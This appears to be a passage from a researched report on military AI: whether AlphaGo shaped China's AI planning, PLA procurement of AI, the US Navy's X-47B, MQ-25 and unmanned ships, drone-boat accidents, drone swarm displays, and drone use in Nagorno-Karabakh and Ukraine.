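In popular accounts, AlphaGo gave China a "Sputnik moment," like the shock Americans felt when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. When China published a national AI plan in July 2017, *The New York Times* reported that the Go defeats had helped inspire it. According to Quartz, the newspaper relied on two unnamed professors who had advised the government. The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017) and Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) repeated the *Times* report, so the three accounts provide little more support than one.

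The professors were in a position to know, but readers can't judge their motives or how much of the drafting they saw. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies who once ran Google's business in China, later made the same comparison under his own name in Newsweek (2019). Lee described the effect on colleagues in the technology industry, so his account is good evidence of how entrepreneurs reacted but much weaker evidence of how generals did.

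Chinese censors told websites that Ke Jie's match against AlphaGo "may not be broadcast live in any form and without exception," contrary to Newsweek's account that most of China watched him lose. Kania suggests that the ban may have had more to do with Google, whose services China blocks, than with the prospect of a Chinese defeat. Official media still covered the event extensively.

The dates also rule out Ke Jie's defeat in Wuzhen as the origin of the government's AI plan. The government published the plan less than two months after he resigned the last game, a sequence that Asia Society includes in its account of China's AI boom. But at the end of May, *The New York Times* had already reported that China was preparing a multibillion-dollar AI initiative, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?* Its sources were two professors who had consulted on the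 plan, so officials must have been working on it well before the match. The match in Seoul came early enough to influence them, while the one in Wuzhen could at most have affected the plan's final wording or publicity.

The story that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment" may have lasted because it helps investors raise money and helps officials justify spending it. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) compared policy documents and news reports with fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. Meng found that the language of international investors and the Chinese state had converged, while the local politics of AI was much more uneven.

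### Other reasons for China to invest in AI

China's government was promoting related technology before AlphaGo was publicly known. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from May 2015, covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing. In May 2016, two months after the match in Seoul, four government departments issued a three-year AI plan that called for an industry worth billions of yuan by 2018. Two months is very little time for four departments to draft and agree on a plan from scratch. The national legislature approved the outline of the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 on March 16, 2016, the day after the match ended.

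Synced (2020) reported on a paper by researchers from 12 Chinese institutions that gave the dates of China's national AI plan as 2015 to 2030. The researchers chose those dates years after 2015, so the paper is only weak evidence that the plan began that early.

Military writers had also taken up the idea. On January 28, 2016, the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, published an article announcing the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution. DeepMind had revealed AlphaGo's first win over a professional player only the day before, too late to have inspired the article. A month earlier, the *People's Daily* had profiled a scientist at a military university who was trying to build an "external brain" for commanders. Both the word intelligentization and its application to command therefore predate AlphaGo's fame.

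Businesses also wanted state support. In 2015 Li Yanhong, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, began campaigning for a national AI project called China Brain. Kania thinks later government policy may partly reflect this lobbying. In early 2017 the government put Baidu in charge of a new national laboratory for deep learning, which uses large neural networks.

The strongest competing explanation for the PLA's interest is the Third Offset strategy, which the Pentagon announced in 2014. An offset strategy uses new technology to cancel out a rival's advantages. The United States had done this with nuclear weapons early in the Cold War and later with stealth aircraft and precision weapons. The Third Offset emphasized AI, robots and teams of people and machines, in response to military advances by China and Russia. PLA strategists followed it from the beginning, and Kania writes that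 their reaction shaped the PLA's priorities.

PLA researchers also studied Deep Green, an older American program. In the mid-2000s, DARPA tried to build software under that program that would generate options for a battlefield commander and predict the outcome of each. Hu Xiaofeng, a leading Chinese war-gaming expert, examined Deep Green in detail, and there were signs that PLA researchers were experimenting with something similar. Deep Green was much closer than a Go program to the decision aids that the Joint Staff Department wanted.

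This attention to American programs came from a fear of falling behind again. The 1991 Gulf War had shown Chinese officers how far their forces lagged in information technology, and the PLA spent the next quarter century trying to catch up. The war was a far more powerful demonstration than AlphaGo, and it made officers alert to the next sign of an American lead. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology work, presented AI as a rare chance to pull ahead.

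US civilian AI policy also offered China a model. The Obama administration published a national research strategy for AI in October 2016, one of three AI reports it issued late that year. Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) compared these reports with China's 2017 plan and found many of the same proposals, such as more long-term research funding and closer work between government and companies. AlphaGo could have made Chinese leaders want a plan, but the American reports are a more obvious source for much of its content.

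Kania treats these causes as compatible. In the Hoover paper, Kania wrote that concern about superior Western AI, which AlphaGo had made visible, prompted the government's support "to some extent." The first steps toward a US strategy appear to have added to this concern.

### The national plan and Xi's call

China's State Council dated its national plan, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), July 8, 2017, and released it on July 20. According to China Justice Observer (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the world's best in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world by 2030. The industry was supposed to be worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, by 2030.

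Defense takes up a small part of the plan. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, defense equipment and "military deduction," which covers war-gaming and simulation. It also told research institutes, universities, companies and the military to share their advances, a policy called military-civil fusion. The plan justifies the effort by calling AI a "new focal point of international competition" and does not mention AlphaGo.

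Foreign readers have disagreed about how seriously to take the plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) called it "not a moonshot," because it lists many loosely connected aims and barely explains how to achieve them beyond spending money. They thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, had promoted the plan partly to stay relevant. They also expected considerable resources to follow and saw military modernization as one of several goals, alongside cheaper health care and better transportation. *AI Policy and China*, a later retrospective by the same translation project, DigiChina, describes the plan's targets for specific dates as educated guesses.

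In October 2017 Xi told the Communist Party's 19th Congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization." This made a term from military journals official policy, though it was only one phrase in a very long report and had no budget or deadline attached. The phrase is easy to miss outside China because the official English version translated it as developing an "intelligent military." That may be why one later study, by a Japanese officer, dates the concept's first appearance at a party congress to 2022, when Xi used the word three times.

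Xi's call did not immediately change the PLA's basic doctrine. In late 2024, the PLA's guiding task was still to win informatized wars. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, Chai and Hsieh (2024) thought the PLA might change this task to winning intelligentized wars as Chinese AI improved. They also expected American technology restrictions and other obstacles to keep China behind the United States in military AI for the near future.

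### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Chinese procurement notices offer a way to check whether any of this reached the people who spend money. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests invite companies to bid on projects, so they are much closer to purchases than speeches or newspaper articles are.

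The CSET team used keyword searches and a language model to pick out the AI-related requests from a larger collection. It also used a language model to translate each document and extract project details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals. They counted a request as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, a definition broad enough to include virtual-reality platforms and data management. The report focuses on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting. It leaves most robots and vehicles for later studies, so it contains little about the drone swarms that Chinese firms have often displayed.

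The PLA's main priorities included help with command decisions. Some units asked for software to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters from news reports, social media and business data. One wanted help for operational commanders planning responses to major events. Another requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. At least one request specified support for deep reinforcement learning, the family of methods by which AlphaGo learned from its own games. CSET notes that the PLA sees decision aids as a way to offset weaknesses in its officer corps, much as Kania had suggested nine years earlier.

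Most of the projects were small, often scheduled to last three to six months, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They take this as a sign that the military was experimenting. The requests were meant partly to attract companies new to military work, so small commercial projects probably make up a larger share of the sample than of Chinese defense spending as a whole.

A request also doesn't show that anyone won the contract, delivered a working product or put it into service. The collection excludes classified programs, which may be the most important. CSET did not count requests by technique or task, because many were vague or covered several, so the study doesn't show what share concerned command. The documents are no longer online and the report does not cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check CSET's readings. The most serious gap for judging AlphaGo's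 influence is the lack of comparable figures from before 2016.

By 2023 the technology had also changed. One of the requests mentioned large foundation models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and Chinese military buyers have since sought systems built on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These tools draw little on AlphaGo's method of searching through possible moves. The study shows that the PLA's interest in AI for command led to many small orders, but they came seven years after the match in Seoul and followed other, more recent demonstrations.

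### Doubts inside the Chinese military

Some PLA writers have questioned whether AI can do what its enthusiasts expect. Kania found warnings as early as 2017 that AI was not "all powerful" and that the military should choose applications to suit its actual needs. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, studied the question more systematically in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which appeared in a journal of the US National Defense University. Takagi reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023.

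Of those articles, 132 discussed intelligentization or the military use of AI. Takagi counted 40 on military decision-making, more than on any other use, and 27 on uncrewed weapons. One argument in the newspaper still drew on Go. AlphaGo had learned from human games, but its successor AlphaZero beat it after practicing only against itself. An AI, the argument went, might therefore learn to predict future wars without studying past ones. This leaves out that AlphaZero needed a perfect copy of the game to practice on.

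Other writers in the same newspaper pointed out that machine learning usually needs large amounts of labeled data, but the data a military collects from reconnaissance and intercepted messages has no labels. Enemy camouflage and deception also mix false data with true. Methods that succeed in speech recognition or on the internet may therefore fail in combat. Several authors worried that weapons could escape control or that fighting could move too fast for political leaders to stop it, and some wanted to keep a human in the loop.

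Takagi concluded that the PLA understands these dangers and knows that it may be overestimating AI. It is going ahead because its theorists believe that AI will create new forms of warfare, and that the army that designs them will have the advantage. Articles in an official newspaper show which views the leadership allows officers to air, but not which ones guide its decisions. They suggest that by 2023 a more informed debate had replaced the excitement of 2016.

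The Party's need for control may also restrain the PLA's use of AI. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent took down two chatbots after they criticized the Communist Party. Kania pointed out that commanders who are reluctant to delegate to junior officers may be just as reluctant to delegate to a machine. The PLA's centralized culture makes decision aids attractive, but it could also prevent officers from giving them real authority.

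### The Pentagon and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven, its best-known AI project, between the two Go matches. On April 26, 2017, Deputy Secretary Robert Work, the leading advocate of the Third Offset, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to find and classify objects in video from drones used against the Islamic State, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Work told the team to organize data labeling, obtain or adapt algorithms, and add them to existing programs of record in 90-day sprints.

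The memo does not mention AlphaGo or any other demonstration. Work justified the project with "numerous studies" and the need to stay ahead of increasingly capable adversaries. The omission is weak evidence that AlphaGo had no influence, since the memo is only two pages long and Work certainly knew about the match. But the backlog of drone video would have been a problem without AlphaGo, and Maven needed software that could recognize images, which AlphaGo could not do. Unlike the desert races, the project also had users waiting for it and a connection to funded programs, and its software later became a program of record.

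### How much the matches changed

Chinese demand for military AI existed before March 2016, at least in research, industrial plans and articles by officers. Secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the PLA already had a formal requirement for software to assist commanders. If it did, AlphaGo could only have sped up the work or raised its priority.

AlphaGo's influence on Chinese military planning is better documented than that of the desert races, because official military writers named AlphaGo when discussing command. The evidence that it influenced the civilian plan of 2017 is weaker. The only direct testimony comes from unnamed advisers, and the American AI reports, Baidu's lobbying and China's earlier plans could account for most of the plan.

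In the two years after the match in Seoul, China's visible response was seminars, a commentary, a national plan and a phrase in Xi's report. China may have bought more in secret, but no known budget line or major program from those years traces back to the match. The purchases CSET found came too late and were too varied to show that the match led to military buying.

The Third Offset and the memory of the Gulf War would probably have led the PLA to invest in AI anyway. AlphaGo's most plausible effect was on which uses of AI PLA officers discussed. Kania noticed in 2017 that the PLA was especially interested in command decisions and war-gaming, while the Pentagon was starting with drone video. A program that outplayed a human strategist would encourage that interest. But Deep Green, a shortage of combat experience and doubts about junior officers would encourage it too, and the public record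 does not show how much of the difference between the two militaries was due to AlphaGo.

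## The US Navy's robot aircraft and robot ships

The X-47B, an unmanned jet, had better prospects than the vehicles that won the desert races, which had no funded buyer, or AlphaGo, which an army could not put into service. The US Navy paid for the jet, flew it from its own carriers and was already planning its successor. But that successor became a tanker instead of the strike plane the Navy had first wanted. DARPA's unmanned ship Sea Hunter, which began trials in 2016, also led to vessels with a different purpose. DARPA designed it to follow submarines, but ten years later the Navy ordered 30 unmanned ships as general carriers of sensors and weapons.

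### What the X-47B did by itself

Northrop Grumman built two X-47Bs under a 2007 contract. They were tailless and about the size of a fighter, with the outline of a stealth aircraft. In July 2013 one of them landed on the carrier USS George H.W. Bush off the coast of Virginia.

A plane landing on a carrier has to catch one of a few steel cables with its hook while the deck moves forward and sometimes pitches. Ordinary satellite navigation can be off by several meters, which is too much for this kind of landing. The ship and the X-47B both took satellite readings, and the ship sent its own to the aircraft. Two receivers close together have nearly the same error, so subtracting one reading from the other removes most of it and gives the aircraft's position relative to the ship. The X-47B used this to steer itself onto the deck. An operator on the ship supervised but had no stick to fly it with,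 and a sailor with a handheld controller moved the aircraft around after it stopped.

The X-47B landed twice that day. On a third approach it detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield on land. In April 2015 it refueled in flight from a contractor's tanker over the Chesapeake Bay, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This was the first autonomous aerial refueling of an unmanned aircraft, according to Northrop Grumman's *X-47B UCAS*.

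The X-47B flights proved that a jet without a pilot could operate from a carrier and refuel from a tanker, and the Navy had asked for little more. Navy budget papers list the program's goals as maturing critical technologies and reducing the risk of bringing such an aircraft aboard a carrier. The program did not test whether the X-47B could find a target, drop a bomb or survive enemy air defenses.

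### How the strike drone became a tanker

The Navy and DARPA began research on a carrier drone in 1999. A year later, the law that set the one-third goal for ground vehicles also set it for deep-strike aircraft, with a 2010 deadline. *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (Gertler, 2015) traces how the drone's mission changed after that. UCLASS, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike program, was supposed to apply the lessons of the X-47B to a working aircraft.

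| Year | Plan | Main missions | Where it would fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Navy research drone | Scouting ahead of crewed attack planes | Defended airspace |
| 2003 | Joint program with the Air Force | Strike, surveillance, attacks on air defenses | Deep in enemy territory |
| 2006 | Navy program, including the X-47B | Strike, surveillance, attacks on air defenses | High-threat areas |
| 2011 | UCLASS requirement | Surveillance and precision strike | Heavily defended airspace |
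| 2012 | Revised UCLASS requirement | Surveillance with light strike | Mostly undefended airspace |

The Pentagon approved the requirement two years before the X-47B landed on a carrier, so the landing did not create the demand. The Pentagon also gave up most of the strike role in December 2012, about seven months before the landing. Senior officers reviewing the requirement made affordability their first priority. By the time of the public landing, the Navy no longer had an approved plan for the kind of combat aircraft the X-47B resembled.

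The publicity did not bring the strike role back. Officials argued for the next two years over whether the UCLASS drone should be mainly for surveillance or for attack, which GAO found delayed the contract by about three years, from 2014 to 2017. In February 2016 the Pentagon's budget request replaced UCLASS with a refueling drone, later named the MQ-25 Stingray. Roll Call's *GAO* (2016) reported that the Navy had planned to spend more than $3 billion on UCLASS through fiscal 2022, while the tanker would cost $2 billion through 2021. The first request for the tanker was $84 million, but USNI News reported that the program could also use $434 million that Congress had already provided for unmanned carrier aircraft.

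In 2018, Boeing won the $805 million contract to develop the MQ-25. Northrop Grumman had left the competition the previous fall, apparently because it could not easily turn the X-47B into a tanker. The X-47B had shown that a drone could receive fuel, but the MQ-25 has to deliver it, which Boeing's demonstrator first did in 2021.

The program has since fallen well behind schedule. The first of the Navy's development aircraft flew in April 2026, five years later than first planned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026). The Navy approved initial production a month later, although flight tests will run until late 2029. GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general have warned about starting production before testing is complete. The Pentagon expects the aircraft to enter service in 2029 and puts the cost at $19.4 billion for 76 aircraft, or about $256 million each.

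### Why the Navy settled on a tanker

The official explanation for the 2012 decision was budget pressure, with the Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare, Dyke Weatherington, attributing the weaker strike role to "fiscal realities." GAO also warned that a drone designed mainly for strike could cost more. But budget pressure explains the 2016 decision less well, because the Pentagon chose to spend money on piloted carrier jets in the same budget plan, speeding up purchases of the F-35 and adding more F/A-18 Super Hornets. Australian Defence Magazine linked the changes to a looming shortage of fighters.

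Disagreement over the mission is the best-documented cause. The title of GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) states that the debate over the drone's role "led to focus on aerial refueling." Breaking Defense's *Good-Bye, UCLASS; Hello, Unmanned Tanker, More F-35Cs In 2017 Budget* (2016) reported that the Pentagon, choosing between a stealth bomber and a lightly armed scout, picked neither. Refueling was useful to almost everyone because the Navy was using Super Hornets as tankers, and a drone that took over this job would free them for combat and let the carrier's other planes fly farther.

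A tanker was also easier to build. A post on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, *we won't be launching sharks with lasers on their foreheads* (2016), argued that refueling was the best first job for the technology available at the time. It cited a defense official who said that the most expensive part of development was the system for moving a drone on, off and around the carrier, which later aircraft could reuse. If so, the X-47B's success did help the tanker, because the X-47B had demonstrated carrier operations.

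Some critics blamed resistance inside the Navy. POGO (2018), a watchdog group, quoted a complaint that the service was "reluctant to embrace" a fully capable combat drone. Aviators had an obvious motive, since a strike drone would compete with their fighters while a tanker would support them. But a motive is weak evidence, and the complaint was about the Navy as a whole. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy's Bold Plan to Unite F-35s With Refueling Drones* (2016) reported that the Pentagon ordered the Navy to switch to a tanker. Pilots' resistance may have prolonged the argument over the mission, but there is little public evidence that it decided the outcome.

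### Sea Hunter looks for a mission

DARPA wanted an uncrewed ship that could trail a quiet diesel-electric submarine for weeks. A submarine is much less dangerous when an enemy knows where it is, but tracking one with a destroyer is expensive. Leidos, a defense contractor, built the 132-foot Sea Hunter for the job, and trials began off California in 2016.

Sea Hunter's software had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, which assign duties according to how two vessels meet. When the paths of two powered ships cross, for example, the one that sees the other on its right must give way. DARPA handed the ship to the Navy in 2018, and it then sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with nobody aboard except when people from an escort vessel briefly boarded to check the engines and electrical systems.

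The Navy bought a sister ship, Seahawk, and used the pair for experiments. A main goal was to find the best way to use unmanned ships, according to the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025). The two ships now perform only a weaker form of the original mission. They do general surveillance and send crewed ships data that can help them hunt submarines, according to C4ISRNet's *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*.

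Plans for more robot ships grew out of this work and Overlord, a separate Pentagon project for bigger ships. The Navy wanted medium ships mainly to carry sensors and large ones to carry extra missiles for the crewed fleet. With weapons and sensors spread over more vessels, the Navy would lose fewer of them when an enemy sank a ship. For fiscal 2022, the Navy requested $434.1 million to develop large unmanned ships and submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2021).

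### Congress demands a 30-day test

Crews on ordinary ships constantly change filters, fix leaks and restart pumps. An unmanned ship has nobody to do this, so a small fault can leave it drifting in mid-ocean. Congress first restricted purchases of medium and large unmanned ships in the fiscal 2021 defense law, and replaced those limits in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) quotes the new rule, under which every construction contract must require the propulsion and electrical systems to run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair. The Navy cannot accept a ship until it certifies that the systems have passed, and it must hold back at least 10 or 20 percent of progress payments, depending on the company's size.

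The Navy can therefore order ships before anyone has proved them reliable, but it can't take delivery. A system can also pass the test without being very reliable. If breakdowns occur at random and average one every 720 hours, a system has a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of passing on its first try. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need to average about 6,800 hours, or more than nine months, between breakdowns. The law allows the test to take place on land, and it does not cover the software that steers the ship.

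The Navy changed its plans for robot ships twice. In 2025 it merged the medium and large ships into one program, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which would carry weapons or sensors in shipping containers. In March 2026 it replaced that program with a "marketplace" of designs that companies considered ready for production (Breaking Defense, *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*). In May it chose seven designs for testing. Two companies sued in July, alleging that the Navy had unfairly excluded them (Ceder, 2026, *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out on MUSV*).

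In September the Navy agreed to buy ten medium ships from each of Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies, at an average of $40 million per ship. Harper (2026) reported in *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* that the agreements followed sea tests of how well the ships sensed their surroundings, avoided collisions and handled a long mission. The first deliveries should come before October 2027. Leidos, which built Sea Hunter, received $15 million and a chance at later orders.

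The Navy has not settled how to use the ships. In 2026, Seahawk became the first medium unmanned ship to deploy with a carrier group, joining that of the Theodore Roosevelt. It can travel a long way without refueling but is slower than the carrier, so the Navy has to find ways to avoid leaving it behind. In February, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, spoke of an "unmanned dilemma" over how to fit such systems into the fleet. In May, leaders of the House Armed Services Committee proposed that the Navy confirm it has a concept for using unmanned ships before it accepts any. Questions about their use were still open in late October, according to Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*.

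### Accidents with smaller boats

The Navy has also been buying speedboat-sized drones, and two accidents in 2025 had causes an engine test would not have caught. In the first, on June 23 in a southern California harbor, a support boat was towing a drone built by BlackSea Technologies out to sea when the drone's autonomy software, made by L3Harris, switched on. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* describes what followed, in a passage that appears in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026).

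The software was programmed to keep the drone 80 meters away from every other object, which was impossible under tow. The drone sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. It then turned back toward the captain, for reasons that remain unclear. Another towboat moved between them, and a third boat rescued the captain. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a command that released the drone's safety lock. Engineers added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their operating mode clearly.

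In July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, one boat stalled off the California coast. While officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. BlackSea and Saronic had each built one of the boats. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge of them.

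The Pentagon responded by pausing a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. After a series of setbacks, the Navy also put the office that bought the boats under review. The Navy had already fired the office's admiral, but because of a complaint upheld by its inspector general rather than the accidents. In April, the office had publicized a successful demonstration on LinkedIn, but the deputy defense secretary's chief of staff replied that the program seemed to duplicate other work and hinted at changes to come.

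The boat builders suffered no lasting harm. In July 2026, US forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to attack a naval maintenance site in Iran, the first American combat strike with sea drones (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). BlackSea's boat took part in its first live-fire exercise the same month. Two months later, Saronic won a production contract for a much larger ship that had gone through more than 140 test scenarios (Schuler, 2026, *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel*). Congress had approved almost $5 billion for maritime drones in the month of the collision, and one embarrassing video was unlikely to outweigh a commitment of that size.

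### Demand before and after the trials

The Navy clearly wanted a carrier drone before the X-47B flew. Whether it wanted a ship like Sea Hunter in advance is less clear. *Unmanned Vehicles for U.S. Naval Forces* (O'Rourke, 2006) reports that the Navy had deployed a small unmanned boat as early as 2003, but there is no public sign that it had a requirement for an ocean-going ship to trail submarines, an idea that came from DARPA.

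Navy budget papers describe both machines as groundwork for later programs. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the Army's records on the desert races, though the Navy owned the prototypes and had to account for them whether or not they influenced later programs. The Navy did not award the tanker contract until five years after the carrier landing, and it did not order the 30 ships until ten years after Sea Hunter's first trials.

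Other causes explain much of the timing. The shortage of fighters made a tanker attractive. Ukraine's cheap, mostly remote-controlled boats had driven back Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and American officers wanted drones to help stop a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The Navy's own fleet was also shrinking. Sea Hunter's demonstration probably affected demand more than the X-47B's, because it introduced the Navy to a type of ship it had not formally requested. The X-47B mainly made it seem practical to operate drones from a carrier, whatever their purpose.

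Neither trial could show what the machine was for, because that depended on what the rest of the fleet lacked and which officers would give up money for it. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 200 officials, found that the Navy had turned few of its robotics projects into acquisition programs over several decades. Robotics projects had to compete for funds with crewed ships, submarines and aircraft carriers, and the senior leaders who supported them kept changing jobs. The tanker had allies from the start because it helped fighter squadrons. Sea Hunter had no similar group of users, and the Navy was still looking for the best use of such ships when it ordered 30 of them.

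## Drone swarms: staged displays compared with combat in Ukraine

The Navy's new robot ships cost about $40 million each, so it orders them by the dozen. Small drones can cost a few thousand dollars, and armed forces hope to launch them by the hundred so a defender runs out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. Military buyers have seen these drones in publicity videos and in wars. The videos advertised more autonomy than soldiers have used in combat, but the wars led to much larger purchases.

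### Perdix and the Chinese swarms

In October 2016, three US Navy fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Perdix, originally designed by MIT students, has a wingspan of about a foot. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office published a video of the flight in January 2017. According to the office, an operator gave the group a task, such as circling a point, and the drones assigned positions among themselves and adjusted if one dropped out.

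China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned defense conglomerate, was staging similar flights. By May 2018 it had flown swarms of 67, 119 and then 200 fixed-wing drones, according to Kania's paper for the Hoover Institution, and official media covered the flights prominently. The Chinese company EHang flew 1,374 drones in a light show that broke a Guinness World Record, and more recent Chinese shows have used over 10,000.

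The number of drones in a display is a poor measure of their ability to coordinate. Shortly before the Perdix flight, Intel flew 500 drones in a light show in Germany. Each followed its own stored path and needed no information about the others.

### How a swarm differs from a script

Swarming means that uncrewed systems coordinate with one another autonomously to accomplish a mission, as the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2024) defines it. The difference from a light show lies in what each drone reacts to. In a scripted formation, drone i has a planned position sᵢ(t) for every moment t. If xᵢ is its actual position, it can steer with the velocity

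vᵢ = k(sᵢ(t) − xᵢ),

where k sets how sharply it corrects an error. The positions of the other drones do not appear in this rule. A simple rule for a swarm is

vᵢ = k Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ − dᵢⱼ),

where the sum covers the neighbors that drone i can see or hear by radio, and dᵢⱼ is the gap it tries to keep from neighbor j. When a neighbor moves, the drone moves too. A working swarm also needs rules for avoiding collisions and dividing up tasks. Each drone usually communicates with only a few neighbors, because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 5,253 among 103 drones to 19,900 among 200.

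A video can't show which rule the drones are following. An engineer could simulate a swarm, record every drone's path, and load the paths into real drones. In calm weather, the scripted flight would look the same as a real swarm. A computer on the ground could also steer every drone by radio and produce the same video, although an enemy could defeat that system by jamming the link.

An outside observer could distinguish a swarm from a scripted formation by disabling a drone at random, because only a swarm could close the gap. But if the organizers choose the drone, they can script the response too. Viewers therefore had to take on trust the most important claim about Perdix, that the group adjusted to losses. Kania makes the same point about the Chinese flights, warning that viewers cannot judge a swarm's autonomy from its size or by watching it. The Chinese air force organized a contest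 to develop more autonomous swarms, which suggests that it wanted more than the existing ones could do.

Even a real swarm may be of little use in combat. Drones that keep formation well may still fail to find a camouflaged tank or tell it from a friendly one, and the public record of these flights includes no test of either ability.

### Whether the displays answered each other

Rivalry may explain the size and publicity of drone swarm displays better than it explains the research behind them. The US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 drones together in 2015. The swarms made public after that had 67 drones (CETC), 103 (the Pentagon's Perdix), 119 (CETC) and 200 (CETC). CETC unveiled its 67 drones in November 2016, after the Perdix flight but before the Pentagon made it public, so neither flight could have been a response to the other. CETC's flight of 119 came five months after the Perdix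 video, which was long enough to add a few aircraft to a planned flight but probably too short to develop a new swarm.

Few purchases followed the Perdix video. The Strategic Capabilities Office looked for companies that could build the drones in batches of up to 1,000, but no large order became public. The office had been dropping Perdix drones from fighters since 2014, so its interest predated the video. In 2026 the Pentagon was still holding a prize contest for controlling swarms with AI models, which suggests that it had no mature system to buy.

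There is better, though later, evidence of Chinese demand. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a *Foreign Affairs* article by CSET researchers who studied the Chinese military's procurement requests. They reported that the military is developing aerial swarms that can identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them. The requests date from about five years or more after CETC's flights, so they can't show that the flights created the demand. An exhibit in China's Military Museum had already depicted a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier, which suggests a longstanding interest in using cheap drones against expensive American ships.

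At its parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets. Chinese officials said all the equipment was already in service. If so, the parade showed what China had already bought, but observers can learn even less about a drone's software from seeing it on a truck than from seeing it fly.

The CSET researchers describe a cycle in which the United States and China push each other to develop new capabilities, and note that some Chinese projects resemble the Pentagon's Replicator Initiative. Each side appears to respond mainly to the other's programs and forces. A video may draw attention to a program, but the program's budget gives a rival more reason to worry.

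### Nagorno-Karabakh

In the fall of 2020, Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in a 44-day war over the Nagorno-Karabakh region. Its Turkish TB2 drones destroyed tanks, artillery and air defenses, and its defense ministry published videos of the strikes almost daily and showed them on screens in the capital. The war advertised the TB2 to other buyers. Poland ordered 24 of the drones in May 2021, although a Russian military buildup near Ukraine that spring gave it another reason to buy.

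The TB2 is mostly a remotely piloted aircraft, and its crews chose the targets and fired the missiles. Azerbaijan also used Israel's Harop, which can circle over an area and dive on a radar, either by itself or under an operator's control. The videos do not show how often the Harop selected targets without an operator, so the war was much better evidence for cheap precision weapons than for autonomy.

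Azerbaijan was also fighting under favorable conditions. Many of the Armenian air defenses were decades old and could not engage a TB2 at its usual altitude. Azerbaijan flew old biplanes as decoys to make the defenses reveal their positions. Ukraine, which had begun buying TB2s in 2019, used them to destroy Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. Once Russia had organized its air defenses and jamming, the drones became too vulnerable for regular strikes near the front. A buyer who had studied only the 2020 war would have overestimated the TB2.

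### How much autonomy Ukraine has used

First-person-view (FPV) drones then came to carry out many of the attacks in Ukraine. An operator wearing goggles sees through the drone's camera and flies the drone into the target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

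Jamming causes many of these failures, and both armies have developed two main remedies. One is to control the drone through a thin optical fiber that unspools behind it, because an enemy can't jam the fiber. This reduces the need for autonomy, since the operator can keep flying the drone. The other is terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a target on the screen and the software follows its image for the last few hundred meters, even if the radio link fails. Under the Pentagon's definitions this is semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the target.

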